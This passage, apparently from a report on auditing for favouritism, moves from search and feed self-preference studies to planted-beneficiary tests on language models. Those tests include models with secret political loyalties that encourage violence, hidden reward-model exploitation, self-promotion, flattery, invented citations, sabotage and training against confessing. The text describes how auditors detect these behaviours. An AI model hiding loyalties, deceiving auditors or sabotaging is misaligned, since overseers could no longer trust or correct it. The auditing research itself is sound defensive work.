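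In his reply, *Revisiting Search Bias at Google*, Edelman defended short queries because bias in popular searches affects the most people. He also pointed out that Google had few rivals to serve as a baseline. The next largest after Bing and Yahoo were firms such as Blekko, with a market share far below 1%. Language-model auditors have more baselines, since they can compare dozens of capable models.

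Agreement between rivals can also be evidence against favouritism. Search Engine Land's *Study* noted that in Edelman and Lockwood's data, Google and Bing both put Google's service first for five terms, including "maps" and "translate". Microsoft had no reason to favour Google, so popularity is the more likely explanation for those five results.

### Whether self-preference serves users

Wright's main objection was that favouring one's own service may be good for users, since people who choose Google's search engine may also like Google's maps. *Defining and Measuring Search Bias*, a summary of Wright's white paper for the International Center for Law & Economics, defines own-content bias as a search engine ranking its own content more prominently than rival engines rank it. By that definition, bias can help users, harm them or make no difference. Wright added that Bing also favoured its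 own content, though it lacked Google's market power, and concluded that the practice must have some efficiency benefit.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because Microsoft also gained from sending people to its own services, so both companies could have been acting in their own interest. Edelman argued that the same practice does more damage when a dominant company does it, because a new review site can hardly grow if Google always puts its own listings first.

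Edelman and Lockwood used click data to test whether users preferred the search engine owner's service. On average, the first result received 72% of clicks. But when people searched Google for "email", only 29% clicked on Gmail, the first result, while 54% clicked on Yahoo Mail, the second. Wright replied that Yahoo had evidently not lost its access to users, which is a fair point about competition but does not explain why Google ranked the less popular choice first. However, "email" was the only Google query for which the reversal was both large and stable.

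The same disagreement applies to language models that recommend their developer's own assistant, since some users probably prefer it. Clicks are less useful as evidence of preference here, because when a chatbot names only one email service, users have no alternative to click on.

A test by the *Wall Street Journal* came closer to holding relevance constant. According to The Markup's *How We Analyzed Google's Search Results* (2020), the newspaper searched Google for the exact titles of videos posted on rival platforms such as Dailymotion and Twitch. YouTube, which Google owns, usually came first and filled most of the slots in the video section. Google told both publications that it gives YouTube no preference. Differences in how well the titles matched can't easily explain the result, although YouTube's popularity may have contributed.

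### Measuring space on Google's results page

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, measured how much of its search results page Google gives itself. Its reporters used software that imitated an iPhone X to run 15,269 searches on topics that trended between November 2019 and January 2020. They coloured each part of the results pages according to who produced it and where its links led, and counted the pixels of each colour.

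Google's own content filled 62.6% of the first screen, and links to other websites filled 19.2%. Advertisements and AMP pages, which outside publishers write but Google stores on its own servers, filled the rest. Over the full first page, other websites had slightly more space than Google, 44.8% compared with 41%.

These percentages depend on what counts as Google's content. The Markup counted the text of answer boxes as Google's, even when Google had taken it from another website, and the link below it as that website's. Google objected, and also wanted AMP pages counted as outside content. Google's share of the first screen ranged from 48.6% to 83.1% across the definitions The Markup tried, but Google had the most space under all of them. An auditor of a language model can check a flagged name by recounting under several reasonable rules about which products and subsidiaries belong to it.

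Google also called the sample unrepresentative and complained that The Markup had not examined any other search engine. The second complaint matters for an audit of favouritism because, without a comparison, the 62.6% figure measures how prominent Google's content is, but not how much of that prominence a neutral engine would have given it. Google said its answer boxes save people time, and they may well do so.

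The choice of phone had a small effect too. On the simulated iPhone, some results led to Apple's app store, which counted as content from outside Google. On an Android phone, those links would have led to Google's store and raised Google's share. The device is part of the input in this kind of audit, as the system prompt is when an auditor tests a chatbot.

### Finding Amazon's brands on Amazon

For *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021), The Markup ran 11,342 popular product searches on Amazon. Its reporters kept the 3,492 that showed at least one Amazon product on the first page, counting both Amazon's own brands and products sold only on Amazon. They compared each group's share of all the listings with its share of first-place listings.

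| Type of listing | Share of all listings | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| Paid advertisement | 17.3% | 59.7% |
| Amazon brand or exclusive | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brand | 76.9% | 20.8% |

Excluding advertisements, Amazon's products made up 7% of first-page listings but took 48% of the first positions. The share of listings is a better baseline than equal treatment of all brands, because every product counted was already relevant enough to reach the first page. But products on the same page can still differ in quality and price.

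To allow for some of these differences, The Markup trained a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision rules, to predict which of the top two unpaid products on a page came first. With seven pieces of information, including star ratings and number of reviews, it was right 73.2% of the time. Removing the information about which products were Amazon's reduced that to 63.5%, while removing any other piece made much less difference.

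The Markup could not see sales, clicks or returns, and left out price because package sizes varied. If Amazon's products were cheaper or sold better, that could explain some of their advantage.

Amazon did not dispute the data. It said it does not favour its own brands in search, and that the listings marked "featured from our brands" are "merchandising placements" rather than search results. Those listings accounted for 83.9% of the first places that went to Amazon's products. Without them, an Amazon product came first in about 3% of the searches. Most of the finding therefore depends on whether these placements count as search results. They appeared alongside the other results in a grid that Amazon's code labelled as search results, so shoppers had little reason to treat them differently.

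The hardest part of the audit was finding out which products belonged to Amazon. No public list existed, so The Markup compiled one from Amazon's search filter, an undocumented data service and the bestseller pages for Amazon devices. The list had 137,428 products but was still incomplete. Many of the brands have names such as Solimo and Goodthreads, which about nine in ten Americans in a survey did not recognise as Amazon's. If an audit recorded only brand names, each would look like a small, fairly successful independent company, so it must also record who owns each brand to show that they have a common beneficiary.

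The Markup suspected Amazon from the start, which affected its choice of searches as well as its labels. It selected searches that contained Amazon products, so its sample could not have revealed favouritism toward an outside supplier in the other 7,850. An auditor without a suspect would have to keep all 11,342 searches and identify the owner of every brand, which is far more work.

### A control group inside Twitter

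Outside auditors can rarely see what a system would have done without its ranking program, but Twitter could. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues, several of whom worked at the company, compared this control group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed.

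They measured how much more likely people with the ranked feed were to see a group's posts:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached / share of control users reached) − 1.

Amplification of 0% means ranking made no difference, and 100% means it doubled the audience. Between April and August 2020, the study measured amplification for 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant.

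Yet when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant relation to party. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party may reach overlapping audiences. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 users to 200. In the first party, both politicians reach the same 100 users without ranking but separate groups of 200 with it, so the party's audience rises from 100 to 400. In the second, they reach separate groups of 100 without ranking but the same 200 users with it, so the party's audience stays at 200.

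The same can happen with language models. If an auditor counts answers that name at least one of a company's brands, the company's rate can rise without any single brand appearing more often, because brands that used to appear together now appear in separate answers.

Labels for news outlets were harder to verify than the party labels. Huszár and colleagues used two published ratings of political bias. With one, outlets on the partisan right gained slightly more than those on the partisan left. With the other, the clearest result was that the partisan left gained less than most other groups. They also removed one outlet at a time to see which differed most from the rest of its group. Fox News gained more than other outlets with its rating, and Breitbart gained less. This step can help find unknown beneficiaries because it can single out one name within a category.

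Members of the control group still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared, which probably made the two groups more alike and the measured effects too small. The experiment also did not show why the right gained more. The ranking relied on predictions of which posts people would like, share or reply to, so differences in how the parties used Twitter could have produced the gap without anyone at the company intending it.

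### Ranking every account by what it gained

Researchers outside Twitter later made a similar comparison without the company's control group. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used data from February 2023 that recorded American users' ranked and chronological feeds at the same time. The researchers matched 188 left-leaning users with 188 right-leaning ones to balance the sample politically, then counted how many of the 376 saw each account in each feed.

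The data covered tens of thousands of accounts, and Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, gained the most. His posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones, an increase of 85, while the next-largest increase was 39. The biggest losers were mostly news organisations, along with the satirical site *The Onion*. Musk was an obvious suspect, but sorting the accounts by gain would have put him first even if nobody had thought of him.

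Right-leaning accounts also gained more than left-leaning ones. That advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for other differences, including how often an account posted material likely to stir up conflict and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. The ranking program may have favoured provocative posts and accounts Musk interacted with, rather than conservative opinions. But Musk interacted with right-leaning accounts about twice as often as chance would predict. If his attention raised an account's visibility, adjusting for it leaves out one way the right benefited. The adjustment therefore helps explain why right-leaning accounts gained more, without changing the finding that they did.

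Real users' feeds reflect their past behaviour, which makes it hard to separate the ranking program's effect from the users' own tastes. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, instead used 120 automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled. Before the 2024 American election, right-leaning accounts benefited most when X, formerly Twitter, recommended posts from accounts that the user did not follow. An audit of a language model through its API is similarly easy to control, but its results may not match what people see in a product that remembers their earlier conversations.

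Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Outside researchers can therefore create a control group if a product lets users turn off the relevant feature. Some chatbots let users turn off web search or memory, but users normally cannot remove the company's system prompt.

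### Sudden changes over time

Some auditors compare a system with its own past. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) tracked Musk's account and other prominent political accounts on X from January to October 2024. Engagement with Musk's posts rose sharply in July.

| Measure | Musk's account | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 1.52 |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 1.34 |
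| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.24 |

The last column divides Musk's growth by the other accounts' growth. For example, his views rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and the others' rose to 1.57 times, so the ratio is 1.52. This removes the considerable increase that all the accounts shared.

Graham and Andrejevic's technical report, *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, points out that the break coincides with Musk's endorsement of Donald Trump on 13 July. Heise's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* notes that someone also tried to assassinate Trump that day. Both events could have drawn more attention to Musk than to other political figures, even if X had changed nothing.

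Graham and Andrejevic cite reports that in 2023 Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts after one of them attracted less attention than a similar post by President Biden. That precedent makes a second boost more plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems. Even proof that X changed its ranking program in July would not show why. A change meant to promote breaking news, for instance, could have helped Musk by accident.

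Comparing the data with a record of known changes can strengthen such evidence. *The news feed is not a black box* compiled 52 documented changes to Facebook's ranking between 2011 and 2020 and tested whether engagement with news changed alongside them. Auditors of language models could keep a similar record of model releases and published system prompts.

Auditors of language models have an advantage over anyone studying a social network, where public interest in Musk can change overnight. They can send a model exactly the same prompts every day, and if web search is off, the day's news can't reach the model unless the company updates it or adds the news to its instructions. A sudden rise in how often the model mentions one name, beyond random variation, is then good evidence that someone changed the model, its instructions or the software around it, though it doesn't show why.

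Complaints from companies are a less reliable sign of change. In *Appendix 1* to their study, Edelman and Lockwood describe how the blog search engine Technorati and the British comparison site Foundem accused Google of pushing them down its rankings. Such complaints can lead investigators to real problems, but companies that fall in a ranking are much more likely to complain than those that rise. After identifying possible losers from complaints, an auditor still has to find out who gained.

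### Evidence that requires legal powers

Authorities can demand evidence that outside auditors cannot collect. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for using its search engine to give its own comparison-shopping service an illegal advantage. The European Union's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. In such a case, traffic data can show whether a ranking change moved customers from rivals to the owner's service, and internal documents can show why the company made the change, which cannot be established by counting search results.

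More evidence does not necessarily settle whether favouritism is harmful. In 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission closed its own investigation of Google. According to The Markup, the agency concluded that the company's prominent placement of its own content "could be plausibly justified as innovations" that improved its product. The European and American authorities examined overlapping practices under different laws and reached different conclusions.

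The European Union has since adopted a more direct rule in its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms may rank their own services. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search breaks this rule by treating Google's shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* that the fine also covers restrictions on developers who sell through Google's app store. The new finding is much closer to what an audit measures than the 2017 case was, because it concerns unequal treatment in the ranking itself rather than the abuse of a dominant position.

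Outside audits can also prompt authorities to use their powers. Before The Markup's investigation, Amazon had told Congress, when asked, that it did not consider which products were its own when ranking them. After the investigation, members of the House Judiciary Committee wrote that Amazon's representatives "may have lied to Congress" and demanded sworn statements and documents, The Markup (2022) reports. The FTC later sued Amazon, and its complaint also alleged that the company ranks its own products first, according to The Markup's *Amazon's Advantage*.

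### Adapting these designs to language models

Twitter's control group is probably the most useful design for AI companies to copy. Twitter set it up in 2016, four years before the period Huszár and colleagues studied, and could later use it to answer a question about political parties. An AI company could keep a small random group of users on an earlier model, or on a version without a new system prompt or advertising feature. Auditors could compare every name in the two groups' answers, including names that nobody suspected when the experiment began. The comparison might be cleaner than Twitter's, because chatbot users do not normally see one another's answers.

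It is hard to choose what the control group should receive. A chronological feed follows a simple rule, although it favours people who post often. Language models have no equivalent, because any comparison model may itself be biased. Auditors can therefore use a control group to measure the effect of one change, but not to learn how an impartial model would respond.

Auditors also need a better measure of relevance than these studies had. Clicks depend partly on the order of the results, and star ratings may reflect how prominently a shop displayed a product in the past. An auditor could collect the suppliers that several language models recommend for the same request and describe each one without its name. Experts who don't know which model chose which supplier could then rate how well each one fits the request. If they rate two suppliers equally but one model nearly always recommends the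 same one of the two, merit is less likely to explain its preference. However, these ratings would leave out the suppliers' reputations.

Measures based on position are harder to adapt to chatbots. Every Amazon search had a first result, and The Markup could measure Google's results page in pixels. A chatbot's answer has no fixed layout and may name a company only to warn the user about it, so a human or model judge has to record what each passage advises the user to do.

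An even greater difference is that a results page also shows the competitors that ranked lower. The Markup could compare Amazon's share of first places with its share of listings because the competing products were on the same page, each with its own identification number. A chatbot's answer usually omits the competitors it doesn't recommend. When the model searches the web first, an auditor with access to the product's logs can recover some of them. If a bank appears in 10% of the documents that the search returns but in 40% of the model's recommendations, the model is adding an advantage. If it appears in 40% of both, the auditor should examine the search program. When the model answers from memory, there are no such documents, so the auditor needs an outside list of competitors, like the one Malthouse and colleagues used.

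## Tests in which a beneficiary was planted for auditors to find

The Markup could show that Amazon's products took first place unusually often, but it couldn't know whether it had missed other favoured sellers. To measure what an audit misses, researchers need a model whose beneficiary they already know. In a planted-beneficiary test, they prepare such a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told the beneficiary can identify it.

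### A politician as the beneficiary

Lamerton and Roger ran the test that comes closest to a search for an unknown beneficiary. Their models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, favoured one politician, but only when a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician. They defined five levels of auditor knowledge and tried five fixed black-box techniques at each level:

- asking the model directly whom it serves;
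- writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting it continue;
- doing the same with what look like the model's private notes;
- dropping the chat format and having the model complete a sentence about the assistant's loyalty;
- letting the model write the user's next messages as well as its own.

Each technique used ten prompts, with three answers to each. The table shows the share of the resulting 150 answers that revealed the loyalty.

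| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the beneficiary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

When the auditor knew only the politician's name, individual techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time. The best result came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model questions, and 5 of its 30 answers revealed the loyalty.

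An answer counted as a detection only if it identified the politician, the activation condition and the harmful encouragement. An answer that revealed only the name was a miss, although an auditor could have followed it up with a name swap. Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be strict, because models often invent a loyalty when asked leading questions about one. Across all the models, their judge model flagged 106 answers, and they confirmed only 71 after reading them.

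They also used Petri, a program from Anthropic in which one model plays the user in a long conversation and another scores the transcript. Unless Petri had both the beneficiary's name and the activation condition, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for the original models. When it had both, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the 20 conversations with each model. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, probably because such a weak model often helps with whatever the user asks. An auditor who didn't compare the loyal models with the originals could easily have identified the wrong model as loyal.

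### What these audits did not try

The results are strong evidence against relying on questions about loyalty. They are much weaker evidence about the searches described in earlier sections, because none of the techniques involved counting names across thousands of answers or running a tournament.

Counting names in answers to ordinary prompts would probably have failed too, because the loyal models answered those prompts very similarly to the original models. A tournament might have worked for an auditor who knew the activation condition, since the models then acted for the right politician in about 70% of test conversations and for others in at most 1%. An auditor could put each of 200 politicians' names into five such conversations, 1,000 in all, and flag any name that brought out the behaviour at least three times. The true beneficiary would have an 84% chance of being flagged, and a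 false flag would be very unlikely. The auditors in the study had only ten prompts per technique, or 20 Petri conversations, which is too few to cover many names.

This calculation is optimistic, because the behaviour appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the test conversations. An auditor who does not know the activation condition must also test many possible conditions. At 20 conversations per combination, testing 25 names under 50 conditions takes 25,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 names takes 2 million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive and suggest starting with the most plausible names and conditions.

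### Confirming the beneficiary with a name swap

Lamerton and Roger got better results by comparing names. They repeated the fully informed audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names in place of the true beneficiary's. With the fixed techniques, 18% of 50 answers were detections for the true beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% for the others.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from these percentages. The 95% interval for the true beneficiary runs from 10% to 31%, and the intervals for the others reach as high as 19%. The true beneficiary had nine detections, and a politician, at 8%, had four. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 12% of the time. In an earlier round with ten answers per name, Lamerton and Roger had seen no meaningful difference. The true beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores for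 its conversations, which supports the later result.

The measured gap between the beneficiary and other people also depends on which names are used for comparison. A less selective version of the same model acted for its beneficiary in 77% of test conversations, but also for other politicians in 19%, mostly those with similar politics to the beneficiary. The model acted for one of these other politicians in 9 of 17 conversations and for another in none of 11. An auditor who used only the first for comparison would have seen a much smaller gap. Including both similar and dissimilar people is therefore useful, and if the similar ones also gain, the beneficiary may be a political camp rather than a person.

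A participant in a July 2026 hackathon found the same contrast between questioning a small model and swapping names in its prompts. When questioned, the model denied having any hidden loyalty. But when given business and legal scenarios that were identical except for the company's name, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other's market power. This was a single small test, and some of the difference could come from what the model had learned about the two companies.

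### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the models. They took 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. Its instructions did not mention politicians or loyalty.

| Planted share of the dataset | Conversations rated 5 | Planted ones among them |
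|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even in the last dataset, a person who read three conversations would have found a planted one. Petri held 300 conversations with the models trained on these datasets, and the loyal behaviour appeared in only three, all when the auditor was fully informed.

A sample of 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12 planted conversations, so the method gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. An auditor needs to find only one to start an investigation, but the sample has to contain one. If planted conversations made up one in 10,000, a sample of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including any, and the auditor would have to rate the whole dataset.

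A harder problem for detecting commercial favouritism is that the planted conversations encouraged political violence, which is alarming whoever benefits. But a conversation that recommends Alder's accounting program to a bakery would get a rating of 1. Counting names in the training data might find that kind of favouritism, but not a preference that arises indirectly, as the brand preferences in Parikh's study did. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade inspection of the data altogether.

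### Four teams and a hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a fourth with only black-box access failed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data.

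The game is only indirect evidence about favouritism, because the objective did not benefit any company or person. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so comparing the four teams cannot show how much each kind of access contributed.

AI agents can play the same auditing game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Individual agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most important tools were those for searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. In one run, an agent suspected from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this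 by chatting with it. Nobody had told the agent to look for bottled water, so this method can find a favoured type of product that nobody has named in advance. But Anthropic developed the agent on the same game, so it may do worse on others.

Black-box results can vary between two versions of the same test. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy of the model from the game. The original model had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's messages, and in 11.4% when made to complete a text about the assistant. Both techniques almost always failed on the copy. One internal feature was active when the copy exploited the flaws, but nobody tested whether an auditor who saw that feature would work out the objective.

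### A benchmark with 56 models

The largest test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Three of the behaviours favour an entity. Some models lean toward Russia's interests when discussing policy, some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and some promote themselves. The other behaviours include flattery and inventing citations.

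The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one other tool. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Agent can have the model continue plain text, write the user's messages or finish an answer the agent has begun | 34.5–35.0% |
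| A helper model writes many plain-text openings at once | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model improved the results mainly by adding variety. When agents had to write plain-text openings themselves, they never used the tool in two-thirds of the attempts. Steering toward honesty made the results worse because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agents followed these false leads.

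Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations. Detection was also harder when the training against confessing was more effective. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, agents did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved their success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a model with real hidden favouritism would resemble, so the best tool's 58% success rate could be far too optimistic.

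The models that favoured Anthropic's researchers show how an auditor might find both a beneficiary and an activation condition without a list of candidates. The agent rarely found the favouritism in ordinary chat. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another when a helper set up conversations in which the model wrote the user's message. The users the model invented often introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, a form of name swap. Both versions came from the groups with weaker training against confessing.

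The lean toward Russia was harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues explain in their summary that ordinary prompts often did not bring it out, so the agent had nothing to notice.

Even when a tool produced useful evidence, the agents could fail to interpret it. One model cheated on programming tests and had an internal feature for the format of competitive programming problems. The agents saw this feature but asked general questions about puzzles and code, without checking for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. This favours using a candidate list, or a search that produces names mechanically, since either gives the auditor specific hypotheses to check.

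### How scoring changes the result

Allowing ten guesses makes an audit look more successful than it would be in practice, because a real auditor would have to investigate all ten. The success rates also average over behaviours such as flattery that appear in ordinary conversation, so they don't measure how often auditors detect favouritism.

*Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a stricter standard. In one of its tests, the planted beneficiary is the soft drink Fanta. The auditor is told that the model has a hidden preference, but not what it is, and must identify it exactly. For a model that prefers owls, guessing that it likes animals counts as a failure. This scoring is sensible when the task is to name the beneficiary. In an actual audit, though, learning that a model favours some soft drink would be useful, because the auditor could then run a tournament among soft drinks.

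A failed audit may also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their main models, built on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model. Theirs was a lower bar, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Researchers should check that the tilt appears under the right conditions before counting a miss against an auditing method.

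### Favouritism that a single answer can reveal

Auditors do much better when the model doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent on five models. The pair identified all three models that openly sabotaged Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

Advertisements inside chatbot answers are similarly easy to detect. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained seven programs to recognise them without a list of brands. Six of the seven had an F1 score of about 0.9 or more on the original test. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that contain an advertisement with the share of advertisements found, and its maximum is 1. Subtle advertisements that gave factual reasons were harder to detect.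 When newer models wrote them, the share found by one of the simpler programs fell from 91% to 43%, while the best program still found 99%.

These programs could judge answers one at a time because somebody had inserted a promotional passage into each advertisement. If a model names Alder where it would otherwise have named Birch, the answer may contain no promotional language. The recommendation could be reasonable, and only the rate of such recommendations would look unusual.

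When advertisements are rare, even an excellent detector can raise more false flags than correct ones. The best program wrongly flagged about 0.2% of answers without an advertisement. If one answer in 1,000 contained an advertisement, a million answers would give roughly 1,000 correct flags and 2,200 false ones. An auditor could still find a beneficiary by counting the names in the flagged passages, provided the false flags were spread over many names.

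### Rare tilts and broad ones

Rarity is a more serious problem when no single answer proves anything. Suppose a tilt shows in one of every 1,000 prompts, and an auditor tries 1,000 independent prompts. The chance of seeing at least one instance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An auditor might want to see five odd recommendations before investigating, because a single one is easy to dismiss. The chance of seeing at least five is about 0.4%. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 8,000 prompts, even if the auditor recognises every instance.

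Instances of favouritism are hard to recognise because the model also names the beneficiary for ordinary reasons. Suppose a model with no tilt toward the beneficiary, Alder, would still name it in 20% of answers. The table compares two tilts over 4,000 independent answers.

| | Broad, mild tilt | Rare, strong tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Every prompt | 1 prompt in 1,000 |
| Chance of naming Alder there | 25% | 100% |
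| Expected mentions without the tilt | 800 | 800 |
| Expected mentions with the tilt | 1,000 | 803 |

Random variation in the count has a standard deviation of about 25. Compared with 4,000 answers from a model without the tilt, the 200 extra mentions give a *z*-value of about 5.4, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 names. The rare tilt adds only three mentions, too few to detect. By counting mentions, an auditor can therefore find a preference too slight for a user to notice, but miss one that determines the answer in a few situations.

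The rare tilt brings Alder far fewer recommendations, but it could still matter if it appeared only in large government purchases. It could also affect many people. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion answers a day, a tilt that appears in one answer in 1,000 would affect a million answers daily.

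Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate rare behaviour from a smaller test. For each prompt, they measure the probability *p* that the model shows the behaviour, even if *p* is tiny, and convert it to the score −ln(−ln *p*). Among the most dangerous prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts tried. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically has a probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 0.2% for the most dangerous in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

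In tests on requests for dangerous information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. An auditor could use the same method to estimate how strongly a model might favour Alder in its most extreme answers. But the auditor must first specify the behaviour, which requires a name to test. The forecast also assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts people will use.
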